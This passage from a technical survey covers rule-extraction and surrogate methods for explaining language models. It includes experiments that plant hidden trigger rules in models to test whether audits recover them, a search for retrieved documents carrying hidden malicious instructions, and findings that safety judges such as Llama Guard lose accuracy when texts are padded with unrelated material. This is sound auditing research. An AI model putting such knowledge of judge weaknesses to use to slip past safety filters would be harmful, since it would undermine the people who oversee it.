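Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods for explaining random forests on 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. Because every split in a forest can be inspected, they could check whether a surrogate used the same variables as the forest it imitated. In a simulation where the outcome followed an exclusive-or rule, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but did poorly at matching the variables the forest used. On two other problems, the method that best matched the variables was the worst at matching the predictions. The researchers conclude that matching a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it. Such mismatches are harder to detect in a language model, which has no splits to inspect. Trees have also failed to recover rules that experimenters planted in a model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that when open language models stood in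 for closed ones, matching predictions likewise did not imply matching feature scores.

### Masked words as features

A tree can use only the features it receives, so the choice of features often matters more than the choice of algorithm. The simplest option is to record which parts of a prompt are present, as LIME does. *ProxySPEX* uses this option to find combinations of words or sentences that jointly affect one answer:

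1. It masks random subsets of the input and records the model's output for each as a number, such as the score of the original answer.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to these numbers. Boosting adds trees one by one, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. It converts the trees into a sum of effects of single parts and combinations, and keeps the largest.
4. If this improves the fit, it re-estimates the effects by regression.

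For the refund model, let r be 1 if the receipt is present and −1 if it is masked, and define d in the same way for the date. The probability of approval is then exactly

0.4 + 0.2r + 0.2d + 0.1rd.

The last term is the interaction. The second refund model from earlier has the same Shapley values, but its formula is 0.5 + 0.2r + 0.2d, with no interaction.

The method relies on the fact that interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical, so when three words matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. Trees find such patterns easily because they add one feature at a time. On film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the slightly smaller combinations contained in a strong interaction were also among the strongest. *ProxySPEX* needed about a tenth as many queries as its predecessor SPEX for an equally good fit, and it predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15 to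 25% better than a linear function did.

The experiments still budgeted about 4,000 to 16,000 queries for a 256-word text. The models tested were small: DistilBERT for the reviews, the image-and-text model CLIP, and open-weight Llama models with at most 8 billion parameters. Boosted trees fitted poorly in simulations with large interactions that had no smaller ones beneath them. The method uses between 500 and 5,000 trees, too many to read, so the reader gets a list of interactions, about 200 for the best fit. The paper acknowledges that these are harder to understand than single scores.

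Features can also come from the task. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds a tree from the answers of a language model that acts as a supervisor. The tree's features and thresholds come from the tests written in the prompt. The tree starts with short rules and lengthens one only when a new answer contradicts it. Situations that no trusted rule covers go back to the language model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare texts in pairs and give reasons, which a statistical model combines into features. This method recovered features better than asking a model for them directly, but it could still miss a feature that influences the answers and never appears in the stated reasons.

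### Simulated patients

An investigator can also write the features into the prompt. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors for cardiovascular disease, including age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. They drew each value at random, turned each patient into a short description and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the ten-year risk. Each model, now several generations old, answered ten times per patient at a temperature of zero. The surrogate was a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each risk factor.

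The surrogates explained between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variation in the models' answers. Han and colleagues also tested them on 357,113 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-term health study, of whom 22,866 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They scored the predictions with the C-index, the share of pairs of people in which the one who has an event sooner also has the higher predicted risk. Guessing scores 0.5. All three surrogates beat two established risk calculators, which scored about 0.726 and 0.720.

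| Model | C-index of its surrogate | Effect of waist–hip ratio | Effect of uric acid | Kidney estimate for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.736 | 0.426 | 0.035 | × 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.740 | 3.948 | 0.053 | × 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.732 | −0.313 | −0.046 | × 1.008 |

The two middle columns give the change in predicted risk, in percentage points, for each unit of the factor.

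The C-index measures how well a surrogate predicts disease, not how well it imitates the language model. A good surrogate of a language model that has learned false medical claims should predict disease badly, which weakens Han and colleagues' argument that an explanation drawn from a surrogate with poor predictions would be irrelevant. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports surrogates that matched a neural network closely but predicted the real outcome worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The 68.3 to 87.6% result is more relevant for judging the explanation.

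The last column comes from a second experiment, on the filtration rate of the kidneys. Until medical experts rejected the practice, a standard equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, which can hide kidney disease. GPT-4 applied almost the same factor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a larger one. This is the study's strongest result because the simulation assigned race independently of age, sex and creatinine, so the factor measures the average effect of changing the stated race in the prompt. This avoids the problem with the refund requests, where two features nearly always occurred together. But independent values also give some simulated patients combinations of measurements that hardly ever occur in real people.

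The errors in cardiovascular risk are less certain. High uric acid and a high waist–hip ratio are associated with higher risk, yet both had negative coefficients for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The coefficient for waist–hip ratio was not statistically significant. The coefficient for uric acid was significant, but a difference of 5 mg/dL changes the predicted risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. At a temperature of zero, the ten answers for one patient are likely to be nearly identical. If the analysis counted them as independent, its confidence intervals are up to three times too narrow, and a corrected interval for uric acid would include zero.

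A linear formula also smooths out patterns in the models' answers. The models' kidney and lung estimates clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' estimates spread out evenly. Han and colleagues count the even spread as an advantage, and it may be one for a medical calculator, but it misdescribes the language model. With the coefficients for GPT-4, the formula even predicts a risk below zero for a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker with normal measurements. A decision tree could not do this, because each leaf predicts an average of answers that the model gave.

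### Typical sentences as features

Many texts, such as reviews and complaints, have no ready-made list of risk factors. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) describes such texts by their similarity to typical sentences, called prototypes. Its method, ProtoSurE, converts every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar sentences and takes the centre of each group as a prototype, labelled with the nearest real sentence. A linear classifier then learns to reproduce the language model's answers from the similarities, and training also adjusts the prototypes.

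In one hotel review, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the score for a positive review. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for a negative review.

Across four small open-weight models and four data sets, ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model 89.6% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 70% for Llama-3.2-3B, when it sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, to over 98% on hotel reviews. The baselines, which include SHAP, can't be compared on this measure because they produce scores rather than predictions. To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that each one ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The average drop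 was 0.192 for ProtoSurE and 0.138 for the best baseline. On GPT-4o-mini, the one proprietary model they tested, the drops were small and nearly equal, at 0.005 for ProtoSurE and 0.004 for the model's own explanations.

For the open-weight models, ProtoSurE also uses word scores computed inside the language model, so it is not purely a black-box method. The scores help little, though. With Llama-3.1-8B, they raised average fidelity from 91.1% to 91.9%. Using more prototypes also generally improves the results, but the experiments used up to 4,000, far more than anyone would read.

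Fidelity of around 90% is also less impressive on an easy task. If two classifiers each judge 95% of reviews correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of reviews. A classifier trained on human labels could therefore reach about the same fidelity as ProtoSurE without any access to the language model. Checking whether the surrogate reproduces the language model's mistakes would be a more telling test.

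### Starting from a known tree

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained language models to imitate a decision tree, rather than fitting a tree to a model's answers. They generated a random tree of depth 7, so they knew the correct path for every input. Each input was a pair of numbers, and each question in the tree compared one of the numbers with a threshold.

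They trained five small open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 2,000 inputs and tested them on 200. Each model gave its answer, 0 or 1, and its explanation in response to separate commands, so neither could influence the other. The explanation listed the comparisons along the path and ended with the class. In a second version, the model first wrote a short coded list of the decisions along the path, then gave the answer and the explanation with that list in its context.

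| Version | Correct answers | Correct explanations | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| With written reasoning | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |

When the models answered without written reasoning, their answers were no better than chance, but their explanations of the tree were nearly always correct, meaning that they ended in the right class. In an explanation, the models write out the comparisons one at a time and can build each on the text before it, whereas they must produce the answer in a single step. An auditor who compared only the explanations with the tree would conclude that the models followed it. But the explanations were useless as accounts of the models' own answers, because the class they stated differed from the answer about half the time.

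When the models wrote out their reasoning, their explanations became less accurate about the tree but more consistent with their answers. With Llama 3 8B, the first decision in the list was right 99.5% of the time and the seventh only 74.5%, and the explanations repeated every mistake. The authors suspected that the models copied from the list, so they flipped decisions in it at random. Almost all the changes carried over into both the explanation and the answer.

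The flips show that both the answer and the explanation depend on the written list. Agreement between them would not have proved this by itself, because they could match without either depending on the list. The flips don't show how the model produced the list. It might have compared each number with its threshold, or recognised which region of the training data the pair fell in. The models were also specially trained to write and use the list, so the result does not carry over to models whose chains of thought developed in other ways.

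## Extracting if-then rules from a model's behaviour

Each path through a decision tree is a rule, but a customer who wants to know why the model approved one request needs only the path that applies to it. Some methods therefore search directly for a rule that explains a single answer. Others collect rules from hundreds of trees to describe a model's behaviour in general. Researchers can also test a rule-extraction method by planting a known rule in a model's behaviour and checking whether the method finds it. This test is hard to set up for methods that produce scores.

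### Anchors: a rule for one answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, later proposed a method that returns a rule instead of scores (*Anchors*, 2018). They point out that LIME's scores do not show which other inputs they apply to. For example, when a classifier calls "This movie is not bad" positive, LIME gives "not" a positive score. A reader who applies that score to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect a positive answer. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to keep the classifier's answer the same, almost regardless of what else in the input changes. Here the anchor is "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the classifier answers positive".

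Two numbers describe an anchor. Let x be the input, f(x) the model's answer to it, and z a random variant of x. For a rule A,

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A).

Precision is the share of variants with the original answer among those that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy the rule. Suppose the refund model has approved a complete, polite request, and the investigator creates variants in which the receipt, the recent date and the polite wording each appear half the time, independently.

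| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.4 | 1 |
| Polite wording | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Receipt | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Recent date | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Receipt and polite wording | 0.6 | 1/4 |
| Receipt and recent date | 0.9 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0.9 | 1/8 |

"Receipt" has a precision of 0.6 because half of the variants with a receipt have a recent date, and the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6. Adding a recent date to the rule raises precision to 0.9. Adding politeness as well halves the coverage without raising precision.

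With long texts, there are too many possible rules to test them all. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with the rule that has no conditions.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition that is true of the input.
3. Generate variants that satisfy each candidate, query the model and estimate the candidate's precision. An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides where to spend the queries. It keeps sampling the candidate that looks best and its strongest rival until the two are far enough apart.
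4. Keep the best ten candidates and extend them in the next round.
5. Among the rules that reach a chosen precision with high confidence, return the one with the largest coverage.

With a precision threshold of 0.8, this search returns "receipt and recent date" for the refund request. Ribeiro and his co-authors use a threshold of 0.95, which no rule for this request can meet. They note that a rule listing every part of the input is a valid anchor, but this assumes that the model always gives the same input the same answer. The refund model approves the unchanged request only nine times in ten. If the investigator uses the model's more likely answer instead of a sampled one, the precision of "receipt and recent date" rises to 1 and that of "receipt" falls to 0.5.

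The result also depends on how the investigator chooses the variants. In the earlier set of 100 requests, 48 of the 50 with a receipt also had a recent date. If the investigator measures precision on those requests, using the more likely answers, "receipt" alone reaches 0.96, above the 0.95 threshold. Its coverage of 0.50 also exceeds the two-condition rule's 0.48, so the explanation omits the date. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words in the rule and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. This produces readable sentences, but the rule holds only for sentences of that kind.

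To test whether anchors help people predict a model's answers, a study showed 26 students explanations of a classifier's answers and asked them to predict its answers to new cases or say "I don't know". After one explanation of an income classifier, students with an anchor were right in 100% of their predictions, and those with LIME scores in 68%. However, the anchor group made predictions for only 43% of the cases, and the LIME group for 89%. On a classifier of rearrests, both groups were right about 98% of the time. After a second explanation of the income classifier, the groups' accuracy was also similar, at 87% for anchors and 90% for LIME. The main benefit of anchors seems to be that people can tell when a rule does not apply. All of the models were simpler than today's language models.

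Anchors become long and apply to few inputs when the model's probabilities for two answers are close. The income classifier gave one person a probability of only 0.57 of earning above $50,000, and the anchor for that answer needed nine of the twelve available facts, including age range, race, occupation and country. Such a rule shows little except that almost any change could reverse the answer. Two anchors with different answers can also apply to the same new input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens.

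The search also takes many queries. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) timed the search for rules explaining how Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, classified short film reviews as positive or negative. Finding one anchor took 513 seconds on average. Their faster version stores an unfinished, general rule from each earlier explanation. For a similar new text, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in that text ("best" might become "nice") and resumes the search from there. This reduced the average time to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. Rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, so the typical rule applied to about a tenth of the variants of a single sentence. Yu and colleagues also required only 40% confidence that a rule met the precision threshold, compared with 95% in the original experiments.

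### Rules about retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For these systems, it is natural to base a rule's conditions on which documents are in the prompt. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of rule. A retention rule lists documents whose presence always leads to a certain kind of answer, whichever other documents are in the prompt. An omission rule lists documents whose absence always leads to that kind of answer, again whichever others are present. The user chooses the kind of answer, such as a wrong or unsafe one, and supplies a test for it, which may be another language model.

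Unlike an anchor, these rules allow no exceptions. A retention rule for a set of documents is valid only if the answer passes the test for that set and for every larger set that contains it. If one set fails, no smaller set inside it can give a valid rule, so the search can skip many queries.

In one of their scenarios, a medical chatbot receives five documents, D1 to D5, and contradicts the clinical evidence whenever D2 and D4 are both present. The search tests all five documents together, then the five sets of four. The error disappears when either D2 or D4 is removed, so the search skips all subsets of those two sets. That leaves four sets to test, which are the three containing D2, D4 and one other document, and the pair itself. The search therefore finds the rule with 10 queries instead of testing all 32 possible sets.

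The savings were smaller with a real model. Rorseth and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini questions from HotpotQA, a data set in which each question should require exactly two documents, and added up to eight irrelevant ones. Ten documents give 1,024 possible sets. Finding all the retention rules took about 500 queries, the omission rules about 250, and both kinds together about 750. They regard ten documents as the practical limit, because the number of sets doubles with each added document, so larger collections require grouping. In another scenario, a safety researcher looks for combinations among 50 documents with hidden malicious instructions. The search tests groups of documents first, drops the groups that appear in no rule and splits the rest. It finds the pair responsible with at most 78 queries.

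A search for rules without exceptions can miss a rule when the model's answers are random. Suppose the three parts of a refund request are treated as documents, and the model approves a request with a receipt and a recent date 90% of the time, whether or not the wording is polite. The rule "receipt and recent date lead to approval" has to hold both with and without polite wording. If the investigator samples one answer for each case, the probability that both are approvals is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the search misses the rule about one time in five. With three irrelevant parts instead of one, there are eight combinations and the probability falls to 0.43. *RUBEN* (2026), which describes a system for finding such rules, acknowledges that randomness in the model or in the test of its answers may change the rules between runs.

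Rorseth and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 HotpotQA questions with five documents each, and derived the expected rules from the data set's labels. Randomness mattered little, as the results hardly changed whether they used one answer or a majority of ten. The search found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones. Nearly all the omission rules it found were expected, but it missed many other expected ones.

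The unexpected rules arose because the models often answered correctly without both of the supposedly necessary documents. Some guessed, probably from what they had learned in training, despite an instruction in the prompt not to guess. Others used documents that the data set labels as irrelevant. For example, one question asks whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and some of the "irrelevant" documents give release dates of early Beastie Boys songs. The unexpected rules may therefore describe what the models did more accurately than the labels do.

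### RuleFit and RuleSHAP

Describing a model's general behaviour takes more than one rule. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, developed for tables of data, takes its rules from many trees and then discards most of them:

1. Grow hundreds of small decision trees by boosting.
2. Turn every point in a tree below the first question into a rule. A tree with three leaves gives four rules, since the intermediate points count as well as the leaves.
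3. For each input, record whether it satisfies each rule, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. Fit a linear function of these ones and zeros, with a penalty that removes most of the rules.

The last step uses a method called LASSO. If yᵢ is the model's output for input i, and rₖ(xᵢ) shows whether that input satisfies rule k, LASSO chooses the coefficients a that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − a₀ − Σₖ aₖrₖ(xᵢ))² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|.

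The first part measures the errors, and the second adds a penalty for every nonzero coefficient. The parameter λ controls the size of the penalty. Friedman and Popescu report that the penalty typically sets 80 to 90% of the coefficients to zero.

For the refund model, one possible result is a list that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.2 for a receipt, 0.2 for a recent date and a further 0.4 for both together. Another list starts at 0.3, subtracts 0.2 if both documents are missing and adds 0.6 if both are present. Both lists reproduce all the probabilities exactly, and they have the same penalty because the coefficients in each add up to 0.8 in absolute value. In the first list, each document is helpful by itself, while in the second, having one document is the normal case. Neither list is evidence of how the model arrives at its probabilities.

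Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, modifies RuleFit with Shapley values to create RuleSHAP. RuleSHAP first calculates each feature's Shapley values over all the inputs and combines them into one weight per feature. When it grows the trees, it considers roughly one feature at each level and is more likely to pick a feature with a large weight. In the LASSO step, it divides the penalty for each rule by the average weight of the features in that rule, so it is more likely to keep rules about important features.

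In the refund example, the weights are 0.5 for the receipt, 0.5 for the date and 0 for politeness. The trees would rarely split on politeness. If they did, a rule combining the receipt with politeness would have an average weight of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a rule combining the receipt with the date, so its penalty would be twice as large.

RuleSHAP also ranks the surviving rules differently from RuleFit, which multiplies the size of a rule's coefficient by √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule. This factor is about 0.1 for a rule that applies to 1% of inputs and 0.5 for a rule that applies to half of them. Sovrano drops the factor because a hidden trigger may affect only a few inputs.

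### Planted rules

Sovrano tested whether these methods recover the right rules by planting rules in five models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model explained thousands of topics related to climate action, health and gender equality, in response to prompts of the form "Explain [topic]".

RuleFit and RuleSHAP need numbers, so the experiment replaced the texts with scores. The model under study rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties:

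- how conceptually dense and how technically complicated it is
- how common, how controversial and how unambiguous it is
- how much it varies between places and over time
- how many fields it spans
- how positively, negatively and neutrally people write about it

Each answer also received seven other scores. Software measured its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. A language model judged whether it framed the topic in a slanted way, overloaded the reader or oversimplified.

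Sovrano then planted the rules with three templates. A program looked up the topic's scores and, if they met the condition, added an instruction to the prompt.

| Template | Condition | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | Commonality of 4 or less | Answer in one sentence (otherwise, in several paragraphs) |
| Two conditions | Commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | Answer in several paragraphs; with positivity of 4 or more, also frame the topic negatively |
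| Disconnected values | As in the two-condition template, plus a separate condition that the number of fields scores 1, 3 or 5 | As in the two-condition template, plus convoluted language for topics that meet the separate condition |

One instruction can affect several of the answer's scores, so the templates give 14 pairs of a condition and an affected score. Three pairs come from the first template, five from the second and six from the third.

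The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which scores each pair by the position of the first extracted rule that exactly matches the planted one. An exact match has the same answer score, the same topic scores and equivalent thresholds. A match in first place scores 1, in second 1/2 and in third 1/3. MRR@1 uses only the top rule, so it is the share of pairs for which that rule is an exact match.

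| Model | Topics | RuleFit: rules returned | RuleFit: MRR@1 | RuleSHAP: rules returned | RuleSHAP: MRR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,179 | 1,096 | 0.29 | 943 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6,858 | 1,681 | 0.36 | 1,391 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 8,846 | 2,489 | 0.50 | 2,316 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,544 | 2,169 | 0.21 | 1,747 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,178 | 1,422 | 0.21 | 1,360 | 0.57 |

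The average MRR@1 was 0.314 for RuleFit and 0.571 for RuleSHAP. With 14 pairs in each of five models, these averages correspond to 22 and 40 exact matches out of 70. Single decision trees produced none, although they returned between 648 and 1,058 rules per model. One likely reason is that a large tree divides all the topics into small groups, so its paths include conditions that were not in the planted rule.

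Most of RuleSHAP's gain comes from using the Shapley weights to choose features for the trees. The number of exact matches falls from 40 to 13 without that step, but only to 33 without the weights in the LASSO step.

RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit also depends on which answer scores are included. Six of the 14 pairs involve scores that software measured directly, such as length. On these, RuleSHAP found 22 of 30 rules and RuleFit found 17. The other eight pairs involve the language model's judgments, and on these RuleSHAP found 18 of 40 rules and RuleFit found 5. Sovrano treats these judgments as supplementary because they may be biased or circular, yet they account for 13 of the 18 rules by which RuleSHAP leads.

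RuleSHAP found 67% of the rules from the first template, 72% from the second and 40% from the third. The 40% figure overstates its ability to find disconnected conditions. A path through a tree can only express a continuous range of scores, so no single rule can represent "1, 3 or 5". The third template also repeats the two-condition instructions, and some of the matches are for those instructions. With GPT-4o, for instance, the top rule for length under the third template was that uncommon, positive topics get longer answers.

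#### Different rules for the same topics

A rule can differ in wording from the planted condition and still select nearly the same topics, so Sovrano also compared the topics that satisfied the extracted rules with those that had triggered the instruction. Sovrano measured the agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

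| Rules considered | RuleFit: median MCC | RuleSHAP: median MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Top rule | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Top 3 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Top 10 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

If half of the topics met a condition and the errors were evenly split, an MCC of 0.76 would mean that the rule classified 88% of topics correctly. By this measure, RuleFit's top rules selected the affected topics about as well as RuleSHAP's, although they were exact matches only about half as often. Most of the missed matches had the right answer score or the right direction of effect but differed in at least one condition or threshold.

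Someone who only wants to predict which topics get a long answer could use either method, but finding out what triggers the long answers requires the right condition. A rule with a similar MCC may use a different property that happens to correlate with that condition. The receipt rule had the same problem, since it matched the refund model on 98 of 100 requests even though it left out the date.

A real auditor would not know which rules to keep, either. RuleSHAP returned 12.4% fewer rules than RuleFit, but that still left between 943 and 2,316 per model across all the answer scores. The ranking helps, since a correct rule that was not ranked first rarely appeared in the next nine. But the ranking does not show which of the top rules are wrong.

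#### An easier search than a real audit

The planted rules use the same 11 scores that the methods search. The program that added the instructions looked up the same numbers that RuleFit and RuleSHAP later received, so the methods always had the right properties on their list, without measurement error. Each score had five levels, so the 11 scores allow only 88 rules with one condition and 3,520 with one condition on each of two scores.

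An auditor of an unmodified model has none of these advantages. Someone has to define the relevant properties in advance, as Sovrano acknowledges, and the one that matters may be missing from the list, like the customer's surname in the refund example. The scores are also somewhat unstable. When Sovrano reworded the scoring prompts for 80 topics, 87.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.70.

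The planted rules were also in the program, not the model. The program checked whether a topic was common and included or omitted an instruction accordingly, and the model only had to follow the instruction when it was in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a method can recover a condition from its effects on the answers, but not whether the method would describe a computation inside a model.

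Some of the planted rules may hardly have affected the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the number of fields and reading difficulty ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 across the models. When a model barely follows the instruction, its answers contain little evidence of the rule, so a failure to extract it is not entirely due to the extraction method.

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the models without planted rules. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B wrote more simply about common topics, and GPT-4o also wrote more about them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the leading rules kept the same direction of effect on new topics 97% of the time. These patterns are stable, but nobody varied the properties one at a time. Common topics may differ from uncommon ones in many other ways that could cause the simpler writing.

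One follow-up experiment did intervene, by adding an instruction to be objective on 173 dense, uncommon and negative topics that a rule had identified as ones Llama 3.1 8B wrote about subjectively. The average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The instruction would probably work on other topics too, so this result does not confirm that density, rarity and negativity caused the subjective writing. A direct test would be to describe the same topic as more or less common and check whether the answer changes. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses for such tests. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) similarly starts by extracting rules with RuleSHAP, then searches for neurons that affect the behaviour.

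### GloVE: rules for a model used as a judge

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, or to flag harmful requests from users. The criteria can be vague, so an auditor may want to know what the judge counts as harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extract the judge's policy in words. Their method uses language models to propose the concepts instead of relying on a fixed list of properties.

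The first stage, CLoVE, explains single decisions. In one example, a user asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly flags the request as harmful.

1. A second language model suggests concepts in favour of each possible verdict. "Cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery" support "harmful", while "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry" support "harmless".
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each verdict, here "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other.
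3. A language model checks each concept against those words and removes concepts that they do not support.
4. The remaining concepts form an explanation: harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

The second stage, GloVE, combines many such explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, and a language model generates several possible labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates whether each concept implies each label, and GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply. After several rounds of merging, each remaining concept gives a rule of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". A new text satisfies the rule if it contains A and at least one of B and C. A violent request without any mitigating context would not satisfy this rule, although another rule might cover it.

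The LIME step links the concepts only loosely to the judge's behaviour. The concepts come from a different model, and the check shows only that they fit the words that influenced the judge. "Cut off" would fit both "violent language" and "cutting off heads", so the check cannot show which of these concepts the judge responds to, if either.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on two small open-weight judges, Granite Guardian with 5 billion parameters and Llama Guard with 8 billion. They compared it with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to influential words. The table gives the fidelity of the extracted rules to each judge.

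| Data set | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

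For Granite Guardian, GloVE matches or beats GELPE on every data set. For Llama Guard, GELPE's average is slightly higher, at 0.80 against 0.78, but its tree almost never gives one of the two verdicts correctly on XSTest and BeaverTails. Its F1 scores, which measure how well the rules identify that verdict, are only 0.08 on XSTest and 0.16 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for GloVE.

The highest figures, for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so the single rule "everything is harmful" would agree with a competent judge nearly every time. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the question about fish. The rules agree with Llama Guard on 60% of XSTest texts, while guessing between the two verdicts would give about 50%.

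Gajcin and colleagues also removed the FactReasoner step. For Granite Guardian, fidelity on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 0.99 to 0, which suggests that a bad label can reverse a rule's effect. For Llama Guard, the results were mixed, and fidelity on OpenAIMod rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Small differences in these figures may be noise, since GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod is 0.83 in the main results but 0.74 in this comparison.

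#### Robustness to paraphrase

In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B altered 100 texts from each of five data sets by adding unrelated material before and after the text, expanding it without changing its meaning, or replacing words with synonyms. The accuracy of GloVE's rules, measured against the data sets' own labels, never fell by more than 0.10. The judges were less stable. On OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29 when unrelated material surrounded the text, and Llama Guard's fell by 0.21 when the text was expanded.

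Gajcin and colleagues present the rules' robustness as a strength. It would be a strength if the rules were replacing the judge, but rules meant to explain the judge should change their verdicts when it does. When unrelated material surrounded the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 0.29, while the rules' accuracy rose by 0.04. The two had been about equally accurate on the full data set. If that was also true of the 100 sampled texts, they must have disagreed on about a third of the altered ones. The paper doesn't report the rules' fidelity on the altered texts, which would have measured this disagreement directly. An auditor who relied on the rules would not learn that padding a text with irrelevant material can change the judge's verdict.

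The rules were also hard for people to use. In a study with 18 participants, one group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw GELPE's, and each person predicted the judge's verdict on ten requests from XSTest. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either set of rules helped. Participants still rated GloVE's rules as more useful.

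## Tying rules to the model's internal activations

A rule with perfect fidelity may still misdescribe how a model reaches its answers, so researchers who have the weights can compare the rule with the model's computation. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers uses these lists and adds to them. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The numbers at every stage are the model's activations. Ablation replaces some of them with a neutral value, such as zero or their average over many texts, and lets the model continue. If one activation in the refund model is positive when a request contains a receipt and zero otherwise, and the model stores this information nowhere else, then setting the activation to zero should lower the approval probability of a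 complete request from 0.9 to 0.3 and leave requests without a receipt unchanged. A rule fitted only to the model's answers does not predict these effects.

### J-Miner: rules over words read from the activations

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned, or trained further, to classify texts. The conditions in the rules are words that the method reads from the fine-tuned model's activations. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight model with 0.8 billion parameters, on six yes-or-no tasks.

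The readout, called the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimates which words a set of activations tends to make the model write, either immediately or later in the text. If h is the list of numbers for one token at layer ℓ, the scores for all tokens in the vocabulary are

r = U · norm(J_ℓ h).

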